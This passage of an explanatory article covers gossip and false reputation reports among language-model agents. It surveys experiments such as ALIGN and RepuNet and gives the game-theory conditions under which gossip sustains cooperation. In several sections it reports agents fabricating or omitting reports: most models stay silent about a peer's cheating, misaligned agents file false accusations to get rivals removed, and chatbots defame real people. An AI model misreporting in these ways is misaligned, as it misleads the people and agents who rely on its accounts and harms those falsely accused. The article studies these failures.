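# Gossip and false reputational reports among language-model agents

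## What is gossip among language-model agents, and why does its truth matter?

Gossip among language-model agents is communication in which one AI agent tells others how an absent third party, either another agent or a person, has behaved. Suppose three agents trade on behalf of their owners. Agent A buys a dataset from agent B, then tells agent C that B took the money and delivered nothing. B has just offered C a good price, but C has never dealt with B and has only A's message to go on. If the message is true, it spares C a loss. If A confused B with another seller, or lied to win B's customers for its own datasets, C turns down an honest trader and B loses a sale.

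### How agents store what they hear

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to interpret its situation and choose actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. The model itself keeps no record between calls. Anything agent C is to remember about agent B must therefore be stored outside the model's parameters, as text or in a database, and the program must return it to the model's input when B turns up again. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a loop in which the agent receives an input, retrieves stored records that seem relevant, acts, and then updates the store. Updating can mean summarising, merging duplicates, settling contradictions or deleting records. Over time, records of single events ("B failed to deliver on Tuesday") may be condensed into a general statement ("B is unreliable") that no longer includes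 the events it was based on.

Both halves of the loop can preserve a falsehood. Du points out that one bad entry can distort an agent's decisions for many steps, because those decisions determine what the agent writes down next. If C avoids B because of what A said, C never gets the experience that would correct the entry. Repeated summarising also removes rare details, such as the fact that A and B compete for the same customers.

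Existing systems differ in how much of a report they keep. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a reputation system in which a listener turns gossip into a record with five fields: the subject's identity, the scenario, the subject's role in it, a verbal description and a score from −1 to 1. When new gossip arrives, the language model reads the old record and the new message and writes a replacement. No formula limits how far one accusation can move the score, and the record has no field for the accuser's name. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ALIGN, which keeps more. Each agent has a private memory of its own dealings and can read a public log of every message, with the round and the sender. An ALIGN agent can therefore look up who accused B and compare the accusation with its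 own experience.

### Can machines gossip at all?

Gossip involves a reporter who sends a message, a subject whom it concerns, and an audience that receives it. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, define gossip as any information about absent others, whether positive, negative or neutral, so "B paid on time" is gossip too. Other definitions are narrower, such as the one in *Silence Is Golden. Six Reasons Inhibiting the Spread of Third-Party Gossip*, which covers only evaluative information that the sender would have withheld in the subject's presence. The broad definition is more useful for machines because it doesn't require guessing what an agent would have said in the subject's presence, and because a neutral statement of fact can lose B a sale just as an insult can.

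Whether machines can gossip is disputed. Two philosophers at the University of Exeter make the fullest argument that they can, in *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*. They start from the view that chatbots "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means producing statements regardless of whether they are true. They argue that some of this output is also gossip, because it concerns an absent person, goes beyond common knowledge, and judges the person against some norm, usually unfavourably.

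Their main case is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*. In February 2023 he published an account of a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then severely restricted the chatbot. Friends and readers later began sending Roose screenshots of hostile answers from other chatbots, some of which ran on models unconnected to Bing. Google's Gemini produced a remark about his sensationalism, and Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs on his failings that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". AI researchers thought online discussion of Sydney had probably entered these models' training data.

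Krueger and Osler distinguish two kinds of chatbot gossip. In bot-to-user gossip, a chatbot gives a human its judgement of someone absent. In bot-to-bot gossip, which they call "feral", the judgement passes from one system to another with no human in between. A person who tells too wild a story about a colleague loses the listener's trust, which keeps human gossip plausible. Krueger and Osler see no such check on gossip between machines. They also expect people to plant stories in chatbots for the machines to spread.

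Krueger and Osler grant that chatbots are not conscious, but argue that gossip from a bot to a user can still create closeness, because companies design chatbots to feel intimate. This is their answer to the objection that chatbots have no motives and no wish to bond with anyone, when bonding is much of what human gossip is for. They claim only that gossip between bots has a similar structure to human gossip. They prefer the word "gossip" to "slander" or "bad-mouthing" because it draws attention to a particular harm, and they note that the borders between these things are blurred among humans too. False advice to eat rocks injures the person who believes it, whereas a false story injures the person it is about, who may lose a job or a tenancy without learning why. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely described an Australian mayor as a convicted briber, and cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article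 as the source of a sexual harassment charge against the legal scholar Jonathan Turley.

The argument is convincing for bot-to-user gossip but weaker for bot-to-bot gossip. Nobody recorded one chatbot telling another about Roose. The charges most likely spread through public web pages and training data, and Krueger and Osler infer that they originated with machines because they know of no human who had made them. Their definition also excludes gossip about celebrities, and Roose is a well-known journalist. Agents that message one another are a clearer case because the sender, recipients and text are all on record.

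Agents gossip without an experimenter's prompting, though less than people do. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) compared Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum whose account holders are AI agents, with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board for humans. They counted only evaluative talk about absent third parties and left out talk about human celebrities. They found gossip in 2.3% of 1,500 randomly sampled Moltbook posts and 13.8% of 1,500 randomly sampled PTT posts. The Moltbook figure rose to 5.3% when they excluded posts that merely carried machine-generated token transactions. About two thirds of the Moltbook gossip concerned other agents, and 22% concerned the agent's own human operator.

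The same data bear on the "feral" charge. Among threads with a usable reply, someone challenged the initial judgement in 65.1% of the human threads but only 21.3% of the agent threads. That fits Krueger and Osler's worry, although the agent figure rests on 61 threads. However, agents on Moltbook that gossiped about other agents pointed to a quotation, log or other document that a reader could check in 36.8% of cases, and bare hearsay was at or below 1% on both forums. Hua and colleagues leave open whether the agents' gossip also serves to bond them.

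### How a report can mislead

A false report misstates what the subject did. Suppose B delivered A's dataset two days late. If A confuses B with another seller in its memory and reports that nothing came, A has made an honest error. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* notes that errors also arise when the audience misreads an accurate message. If A writes that B is always late, A exaggerates. Exaggeration can also be favorable. In an experiment with human players that Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) review in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, some gossipers overstated another player's contribution to get others to cooperate with that player.

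A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a cheating peer and checked whether their final reports mentioned the cheating. Of the agents told to expect an auditor, 31.0% mentioned it, compared with 29.0% of the rest, a difference too small to count as an effect. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus disclosed the cheating in at least 90% of its reports and Claude Sonnet in 86.7%, while the other models disclosed it in 0% to 20%. Readers who assume that no mention of cheating means no cheating occurred would be badly misled by most of these models.

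Fabrication is a false report that the reporter knows to be untrue. It can be blame, as when A has the dataset but tells C that B sent nothing, or praise, as when B cheated and A, its accomplice, vouches for it. It is contentious to say that a language model "knows" something, but experiments can give the word a practical meaning. Zhu and colleagues put the subject's actual choice into the reporter's prompt before asking for a message. A message that contradicts the prompt is then demonstrably false, and any reasoning text in which the agent plans to mislead is evidence that the falsehood was deliberate.

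Wu and colleagues explain that false praise gives a cheat the good reputation it needs to exploit those who cooperate. False blame can make two cooperative parties distrust each other and refuse to cooperate, which then seems to confirm the original lie. Wu and colleagues also distinguish errors from strategic lies. Modelers usually treat error as background noise at a fixed rate, whereas a lie that benefits the liar tends to spread because others copy what succeeds.

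How much harm this does depends on the audience as well as the reporter. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) argue in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* that gossip supports cooperation only if it is true or people can detect when it is false. They examined two cues that people might use: whether several independent sources agree, and whether the reporter's interests conflict with the subject's. C could use both by asking B's other customers and finding out whether A sells datasets. Cross-checking means comparing a report with independent reports or one's own experience before acting on it. It can still lead an audience to accept a false report, or to discount a true warning and lose its money to a cheat. Research on humans long neglected the problem. Giardini and colleagues observe that researchers assumed gossip was honest in almost all models and experiments.

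### The donation game

To tell a false report from a true one, a researcher has to know what the subject did. Simple games make this possible, and the donation game is the standard one for studying reputation. One agent is the donor and the other is the recipient. The donor can either give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse. With c = 1 and b = 5, the payoffs for one round are as follows.

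| Donor's choice | Donor | Recipient | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving increases the pair's combined payoff but leaves the donor worse off. In Zhu and colleagues' version, agents change roles and partners after every round. If everyone gives, each agent gives up 1 in one round and receives 5 in the next, an average of 2 per round. An agent that always refuses to give averages 2.5 if others keep giving to it.

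In direct reciprocity, B helps A because A helped B. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by never pairing the same two agents twice. That leaves indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others. For example, D gives to B because B gave to A. B's return comes later, so its present value depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a payoff is multiplied for each round of delay. At a factor of 0.9, the 5 units B hopes to receive next round are worth 4.5 now, well above the 1 unit B gives up by helping A. At 0.1 they are worth 0.5, so B does better to refuse.

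Indirect reciprocity also requires that D can find out what B did. Under private observation, only the donor and the recipient see the choice, so an agent can refuse everyone and still meet each new partner with a clean record. Under public observation, the whole population sees every choice. Under gossip-based observation, only the pair sees the choice, but the recipient then broadcasts a message about it. The population learns as much from truthful reports as it would from watching, but false reports can leave it worse informed than if it had heard nothing. Whether gossip keeps agents giving also depends on the costs, the benefits and the discount factor.

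### What depends on the truth of reports

Reputation matters most where an agent deals with many counterparts but meets each only once or twice. No single victim can then punish it for cheating or bullying, so the restraint has to come from others who hear of it. In the donation game, an agent that refuses to give stops receiving once others learn of it, and its average payoff falls from 2.5 to 0. If the population believes a false accusation of refusing against an agent that always gives, that agent also stops receiving. It then loses 1 every second round if it goes on giving, so it does better to start refusing, as it was accused of doing.

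Simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) show how false reports can undermine enforcement. Agents competed for reward under a set of rules, and any report of a violation immediately removed the accused from the competition. Half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code and harmful advice. In two of the three environments, many of these agents' reports were false, and the mechanism removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers. Following the rules therefore gave an agent almost no protection, and a rival that could file a believable false report could also threaten to do so.

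## How can gossip sustain cooperation, and how much falsehood can it bear?

Gossip sustains cooperation when an agent that refuses to help loses more in later rounds than it saves by refusing. Game theory gives the exact condition for this in the donation game, with cost c and benefit b. The same reasoning shows how many reports can be wrong before helping no longer benefits the agent.

### Why self-interested agents refuse without gossip

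In their theory for ALIGN, Zhu and colleagues assume that every agent cares only about its own payoff. They look for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of plans, one per agent, such that no agent could gain by changing its own plan at any point, whatever has happened before.

Accurate gossip makes no difference if the game has a known last round. The donor in that round refuses to give because no rounds remain in which it could be rewarded. The donor in the round before knows that the last donor will refuse regardless, so it has nothing to gain by giving and refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so everyone refuses from the start, even if the whole population sees every choice.

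Even when the game has no last round, agents refuse to give under private observation. The donor's later partners never learn what it chose, so they treat it the same whether it gives or refuses, and giving lowers its payoff by c.

The calculation for endless dealings also applies to dealings that will eventually stop, if the agent does not know when and expects each round to lead to another with a fixed probability. That probability is then the discount factor, γ.

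### When public reports make giving worthwhile

Now let everyone in an endless game see every choice. Zhu and colleagues consider a harsh rule that makes the arithmetic simple: all agents give until someone refuses, and after the first refusal all agents refuse for ever. Because donor and recipient roles alternate, an agent that gives now can expect to pay c, receive b in the next round, pay c again in the round after that, and so on. The present value of this stream is

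V = −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …

Giving now and receiving in the next round is together worth γb − c. The next such pair begins two rounds later, so its present value is γ² times as large, and the one after that γ⁴ times as large. Adding them all gives

V = (γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. Giving therefore pays if V is at least 0. For any γ below 1 the denominator is positive, so the condition is γb ≥ c, or

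γ ≥ c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. At γ = 0.9, a donor in a giving population can expect a present value of 18.4 units.

Gossip can replace universal observation. Suppose each recipient truthfully broadcasts what the donor did, and donors give to everyone except agents reported to have refused. As under the harsh rule, an agent that refuses loses all later donations and the threshold is c/b, but now only that agent is punished.

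### Why the theory does not guarantee honest reports

The theory shows that cooperation is possible in the endless game with gossip, but not that agents will arrive at it. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, because if all other agents refuse whatever the messages contain, an agent that gives loses c and gains nothing. Zhu and colleagues point out that untruthful messages also destroy cooperation. Once recipients' messages no longer depend on what donors did, an agent that gives can expect no better treatment than one that refuses, so it has no reason to give.

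In the proof, reporters also have no positive reason to be honest. An agent's future income depends on what others report about it. Its own report about a donor it will never meet again doesn't affect that income, so it earns the same whether it lies or tells the truth. Even a small gain from lying would make lying the better choice, and a seller has such a gain when it reports on an agent it competes with for customers.

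The proof also leaves out a case that matters in practice. Suppose a donor in good standing refuses a recipient with a bad report, as the strategy requires. The recipient truthfully reports the refusal, and the donor loses its good standing. If γ is above c/b, the donor would do better to give even to a known cheat, and then nobody punishes cheats. Theorists of human cooperation deal with this through "justified punishment". Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, note that eight types of norm can keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. All eight let a good agent refuse a bad one without losing its good standing. For gossip to work this way, a report must include the reason for a refusal, or the audience must look up who the recipient was.

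### How much error giving can survive

This section extends Zhu and colleagues' analysis to calculate how many wrong reports their mechanism can tolerate, a calculation they do not make. Suppose a recipient reports a giver as a refuser with probability e, and a refuser as a giver with probability d. A single report of refusal, true or false, permanently excludes an agent from giving and receiving. Assume also that all partners are in good standing.

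Let K be the present value of coming out of a turn as donor with a good report. The agent will receive b in the next round and be a donor again in the round after that, so K = γb + γ²V, where V is now the value of being a donor who gives. Such a donor pays c and gets a good report with probability 1 − e, so V = −c + (1 − e)K. Putting the second equation into the first and solving for K gives

K = γ(b − γc) / (1 − (1 − e)γ²)

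A donor that refuses pays nothing and still gets a good report with probability d. Giving thus raises the chance of a good report from d to 1 − e, and it pays if (1 − e − d)K is at least c. Written out, the condition is

(1 − e − d)γ(b − γc) ≥ c(1 − (1 − e)γ²)

With no errors, this condition reduces to γ ≥ c/b. Take b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. If one report in five is wrong in each direction (e = d = 0.2), the left side is 1.134 and the right side is 0.352, so a self-interested agent gives. If two in five are wrong (e = d = 0.4), the left side falls to 0.378 and the right side rises to 0.514, so the agent refuses. The two sides are equal when the error rate in each direction is about 37%.

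False accusations do more damage than undetected refusals because they also cut short the good standing that makes giving worthwhile. In the same example, if recipients report every refusal correctly, giving is worthwhile until about 63% of the reports on givers are false accusations. If they never accuse a giver falsely, giving is worthwhile until about 90% of refusals escape detection. When e + d = 1, as happens if recipients condemn everyone or praise everyone, reports carry no information and giving is never worthwhile.

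The condition concerns an agent's incentive, not whether the group can sustain cooperation. At e = 0.2, only about 11% of agents that always give would still be in good standing after ten turns as donor. The assumption that partners are in good standing would fail well before then. Letting excluded agents back in would slow the loss, but it would also reduce the penalty for refusing.

Earlier models of human cooperation contain a similar limit. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) use μ for the probability that an agent assigns someone the wrong reputation. The ability to tell good from bad is then 1 − 2μ, which must exceed c/b. This is the factor 1 − e − d when both error rates are μ. With b = 3 and c = 1, μ must stay below 1/3.

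Cooperation depends on how widely reputations are known as well as how accurate they are. In the classic model that Vallinder and Hughes summarise, donors know a recipient's reputation only with probability q. Helping those with a good record keeps free riders from spreading only if qb > c, where b is the recipient's benefit and c is what the donor gives up. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, Giardini and Vilone (2016) likewise found in simulations that cooperation needed a large quantity of gossip, though how agents were grouped could reduce the effect of transmission errors.

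All these limits are for a fixed error rate, but lies can spread. Számadó and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents, each using one of four reporting strategies: report honestly, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or reverse the truth. At the start, 80% reported honestly and 80% followed a cooperative strategy. Successful strategies then became more common. They ran the simulation 1,700 times under each of four norms for judging others.

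| Norm | How it judges a donor facing a recipient with a bad reputation | Runs in which cooperation survived, of 1,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | Good whether it gives or refuses | 96 |
| Shunning | Bad whether it gives or punishes | 89 |
| Scoring | Good if it gives, bad if it punishes | 2 |
| Stern judging | Bad if it gives, good if it refuses | 0 |

Starting with 90% honest reporters and 90% cooperators hardly changed these numbers. By the end of the runs, the mix of reporting strategies looked random, because nothing in the game rewarded honesty or penalised lying. Honest agents made the problem worse by passing on lies they believed. The collapse shows what happens when listeners are uncritical, since these simulated agents adopted whatever opinion they heard. ALIGN agents, by contrast, can compare a message with their own experience and see who sent it.

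### How ALIGN puts the theory to the test

Language models need not follow equilibrium reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether their agents would settle on giving or on universal refusal. Each ALIGN agent has two modules, which call the same language model with different prompts. The action module reads the agent's private memory and the public log of messages, then chooses what to do. After an encounter, the agent that saw the action uses its gossip module to write a public message of fewer than 150 words, choosing one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. Agents also write short reflections on how to improve their payoff and store them in memory.

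The prompts described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and stated the discount factor. They did not instruct it to cooperate or to track reputations, but they did contain strong hints. The donor's prompt stated that the recipient would publish a permanent message about the donor's choice, and the prompts in the main benchmark also included instructions for checking whether a plan is an equilibrium. ALIGN therefore tests whether models can apply reputational reasoning when given the materials for it, not whether they would discover it on their own.

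Zhu and colleagues ran eight models in four settings, with five random seeds for each combination:

- the donation game;
- a two-way version in which both partners choose at once, which makes each encounter a prisoner's dilemma;
- an investment game in which the money an investor hands over triples in value and the partner decides how much to return;
- a market in which buyers review sellers.

The donation game used b = 5, c = 1 and a default discount factor of 0.99. Nine agents played 36 rounds, and each acted as donor four times. The "endless" game also stopped after 36 rounds, although the agents were told that play would continue indefinitely. The results therefore show how models respond to the prospect of an endless game, but not whether cooperation would last for hundreds of rounds.

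### What gossip changed

The table shows how often donors gave. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. The finite game had a known last round and the default discount factor.

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Same, γ = 0.5 | Same, γ = 0.1 | Finite, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
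| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Gossip raised giving in all eight models, from zero in six of them. This is strong evidence that public messages can make self-interested agents cooperate. The effect held despite some falsehood, as the agents were free to lie and sometimes praised refusers or criticised givers. Its size is less certain for Qwen3 and Gemini, where the standard errors were 24 and 22 percentage points because separate runs of the same model ended very differently.

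The largest practical gain was in the market, where sellers could save money by supplying low quality and buyers could protect themselves by choosing a cheap standard product over an expensive customised one. With DeepSeek Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%. GPT-4o Mini earned about the same with or without reviews. In the investment game, gossip raised DeepSeek Reasoner's average return from 0 to 54.5, while Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without it. In the two-way game, gossip raised cooperation from 0% to 100% for DeepSeek Reasoner but only to 17% for LLaMA, which also started at 0%.

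Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate only when it is in their interest, whereas chat models often cooperate even when it is not. In the finite donation game with gossip, where theory predicts refusal, all four reasoning models gave at most 2% of the time, while GPT-4o Mini gave 96% of the time and LLaMA 54%. The published figures for this game without gossip duplicate those of the two-way game, so we cannot tell how much of this giving was due to gossip. In the finite two-way game, gossip raised GPT-4o Mini's cooperation from 23% to 84%, although a self-interested agent should not have responded to it.

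Varying the discount factor provides a sharper test, because the threshold in this game is 0.2. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini behaved much as the theory predicts, almost always refusing at 0.1 and mostly giving at 0.5. In one recorded reflection at 0.5, DeepSeek Reasoner calculated the value of giving as about 2, which agrees with the formula for V. It calculated the value of refusing as −0.333, which matches an agent that refuses once and then keeps giving although nobody gives to it. It correctly concluded that giving was better, though an excluded agent could stop giving and get 0.

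Other models fit the theory less well. Kimi-K2, which Zhu and colleagues class as a reasoning model, gave 52% of the time at a discount factor of 0.1. LLaMA gave more often at 0.1 than at 0.5. At the default factor, the four chat models gave 87% of the time on average and the four reasoning models 85%. The evidence for the claim that reasoning makes agents cooperate strategically therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini.

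Removing parts of the design affected the models differently. When the prompts did not explain equilibrium, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini gave every time, LLaMA's rate of giving fell from 94% to 58%, and Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%. Without stored reflections, gossip was still enough for six models to give at least 97% of the time, but Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped giving altogether.

### Do the words matter?

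Classic models of reputation reduce gossip to a label, good or bad. To test whether language adds anything, Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages in the endless donation game with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, while in the other nobody told them what the digits meant.

| Model | Written messages | Digit with agreed meaning | Digit without agreed meaning |
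|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% |

When the signals had no agreed meaning, cooperation collapsed in most models. One recorded encounter between two o4-mini agents shows why. The donor refused because it saw no guarantee that a good signal would benefit it. The recipient then used the obvious code and sent a 0 to mark the refusal, but the donor could not count on others to use that code or act on it.

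Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits cannot fully replace language even when agents share a code, because four of the eight models gave less often with digits than with written messages. The evidence for this is weak, since each of the four differences is at most about 1.2 times its standard error and the other four models did as well or slightly better with digits. The test does clearly show that agents need a shared understanding of what a report means. They already have this for ordinary language from training, but they have to agree on a new code first.

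Words may still matter in harder cases, because a written message can show whether a donor refused an honest agent or a known cheat, and a digit cannot. Justified punishment requires that distinction. The test did not measure how often agents used messages in this way.

### Records instead of reports

Before ALIGN, Vallinder and Hughes studied indirect reciprocity among language-model agents without gossip. Each donor saw what its recipient had given when it was last a donor, what that earlier recipient had given before that, and so on, up to three rounds back. The program supplied these records, so they were always true. Vallinder and Hughes suggested that later work could let recipients write reviews of donors.

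Twelve agents, all running on the same model, began with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. A donor could give away any part of its resources, and the recipient received double that amount. The richer half then passed to the next generation, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs per model.

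Even with perfect records, the outcome depended on the model and on how a run began. Giving rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little on average with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in the three runs that started with average gifts of 50% to 54% of the donor's resources and failed in the two that started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group is bound to end in mutual refusal if its initial generosity is below some threshold. This fits the theory, in which giving and universal refusal are both equilibria and the starting point can determine which one a group reaches.

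Selection may not be the whole explanation. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that Claude's new agents were more generous than the survivors they had read about, and that GPT-4o's new agents were less generous. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes the same gap and includes a neutral condition in its own experiment to separate such drift from selection.

Newer models responded much less to records. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six model set-ups, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games that pit self-interest against the common good. On a payoff scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the agents averaged 0.07 with no mechanism to support cooperation and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner. With records of a new partner's own past encounters, they averaged 0.32. Adding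 the histories of that partner's earlier partners lowered the average to 0.23. Vallinder and Hughes had found the opposite for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose cooperation weakened or vanished when they saw only one step of the chain.

The agents in *CoopEval* used the records mainly to punish. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record earned no reward. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts and of what ALIGN found for DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini. Tewolde and colleagues varied the probability of another round only in the prisoner's dilemma, and only between 0.7 and 0.9. Permanent punishment can sustain cooperation in that game at any probability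 of 0.5 or more, so they did not test what happens when the probability is too low to make cooperation worthwhile.

ALIGN's cooperation rates of 60% to 100% may not hold for language models in general. All eight of its models date from 2024 or 2025, and its prompts, games and messages differ from those in *CoopEval*, so the gap between the two studies has several possible causes. The GPT-4o family's behaviour varied greatly between experiments. GPT-4o Mini was ALIGN's most generous model without gossip, while groups of GPT-4o agents drifted towards refusal in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games without any mechanism. The other five model set-ups almost always defected there, as six of ALIGN's eight models did when no one would hear about their choices.

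## What do agents say about others when they have no reason to lie?

In the theory behind ALIGN, reporters gain nothing by telling the truth or by lying. In experiments, language models readily praise agents that cooperate, are less consistent in criticising those that do not, and sometimes misstate what happened for no evident gain.

### How agents gossip in RepuNet

RepuNet, which Ren and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in May 2026, lets agents stay silent, whereas ALIGN requires every recipient to publish a message.

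Suppose agent A has just dealt with agent B. A writes or revises a reputation record for B, and another for itself that describes how it thinks others see it. It also decides whether it wants to deal with B again. Gossip then takes up to six steps:

1. A reads its memory of the encounter and a description of its own character, then answers yes or no to whether it would like to gossip about B.
2. If the answer is yes, A chooses a listener, C, from its network, using the reputations in its database.
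3. A gives C its view of B in ordinary language, and C condenses this into a few simple sentences.
4. C rates the message on a five-point scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible". It considers A's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found uncredible. It also decides whether to pass the message on.
5. C writes a reputation record for B, or revises the one it has.
6. If C has dealt with B before, it decides whether to cut the tie.

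C also stores the message itself, with A's name and the credibility rating.

To score B, C considers how trustworthy, helpful and competent B seems. It then divides a weight of 1 among five levels: very bad, bad, neutral, good and very good. These levels could count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 would then give B a score of 0.4. After an accusation, C might change the weights to 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which would lower the score to −0.45. C is prompted to trust gossip more when it is more credible.

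Ties are one-way, so a tie from C to B means only that C is willing to deal with B in future. Agents form ties only after meeting, so gossip can end a tie but cannot create one. Praise for a stranger therefore changes only a score, while criticism of an acquaintance can make that agent lose a partner.

### Cooperation with and without gossip

Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents that began with no ties. Each agent had a name, an age, a nationality and a character. Ten were self-interested and ten were altruistic or community-minded. All ran on GPT-4o Mini, and each of three scenarios had five runs:

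- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two agents choose at the same time. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.
- **Energy saving.** Agents decide whether to join a voluntary programme that reduces electricity demand for everyone but inconveniences those who take part. They talk in pairs and can change their decision every five rounds.
- **Investment.** A trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles and the trustee either keeps to the agreement or breaks it. Each agent starts with 10 units.

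The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds, with the margins that Ren and colleagues report.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% (±4) | 85% (±3) | 98% (±2) |
| Reputation records, no gossip | 90% (±4) | 81% (±4) | 96% (±1) |
| Gossip, no reputation records | 46% (±21) | 29% (±7) | 26% (±34) |
| Neither | 9% (±7) | 19% (±6) | 17% (±8) |

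RepuNet had a very large effect on cooperation, but gossip contributed little to it. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by 2 to 4 percentage points, which is within the reported margins. Gossip without reputation records may have helped in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation was 46% with gossip alone and 9% with neither, but the runs varied widely. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% when they removed either the reputation records or the whole system, but their table supports this only for the whole system.

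RepuNet agents could meet the same partners repeatedly, so they could learn from experience who cooperated. They could also cut ties with partners that had treated them badly. In ALIGN, no pair met twice, so agents could judge a partner only by gossip. RepuNet therefore provides little evidence about how useful gossip is among strangers.

The overall result also held with two models other than GPT-4o Mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ren and colleagues did not remove gossip separately for these two models.

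Ren and colleagues also report that "dishonesty", meaning trustees breaking agreements, made networks collapse in the investment scenario without RepuNet. They measured the tone of the gossip but not whether it was true.

### Do agents prefer to pass on praise?

In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. Ren and colleagues used an automatic classifier built for Twitter posts to label each message positive, neutral or negative. They do not report the total number of messages. In their example, an agent praises Isabella, one of the community-minded characters, for seeing the programme as an opportunity for the community.

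Ren and colleagues conclude that agents, unlike people, prefer to share positive gossip. They cite Eric Foster's 2004 review of gossip research for the human pattern. They did not have people discuss the same programme, so the difference could come from the setting as well as the speakers.

The 90% figure does not by itself show a bias, because there may have been little to criticise. By the end of the runs, 85% of agents were taking part in the programme. If every agent had praised those who took part and criticised those who did not, about 85% of the gossip would have been positive. Participation may have been lower in earlier rounds, which would make a bias more likely. Testing for one would require knowing how often agents criticised those who refused to take part.

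Praise in RepuNet also does not necessarily mean that the praised agent cooperated. Each agent judges others by the values in its own description, so a self-interested agent may approve of a neighbour who refuses to be inconvenienced. The agents in this scenario mostly talked, so they could praise a neighbour's opinions without knowing what the neighbour would do.

The character descriptions are a plausible cause of the praise, since several of the ten community-minded agents value harmony or unity. Developers' training of chat models to be polite could also contribute. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because all the agents in this scenario ran on one model and Ren and colleagues did not vary the prompts. The wording of the gossip prompts is an unlikely cause because it seems to encourage criticism. The prompt for deciding whether to gossip suggests sharing one's view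 when it differs from someone else's, and the form that listeners fill in calls the subject the "complained agent".

### What ALIGN agents said about refusers

ALIGN provides a better test because Zhu and colleagues sorted messages by what the agent being discussed had done. They counted mocking, complaint and criticism as negative tones.

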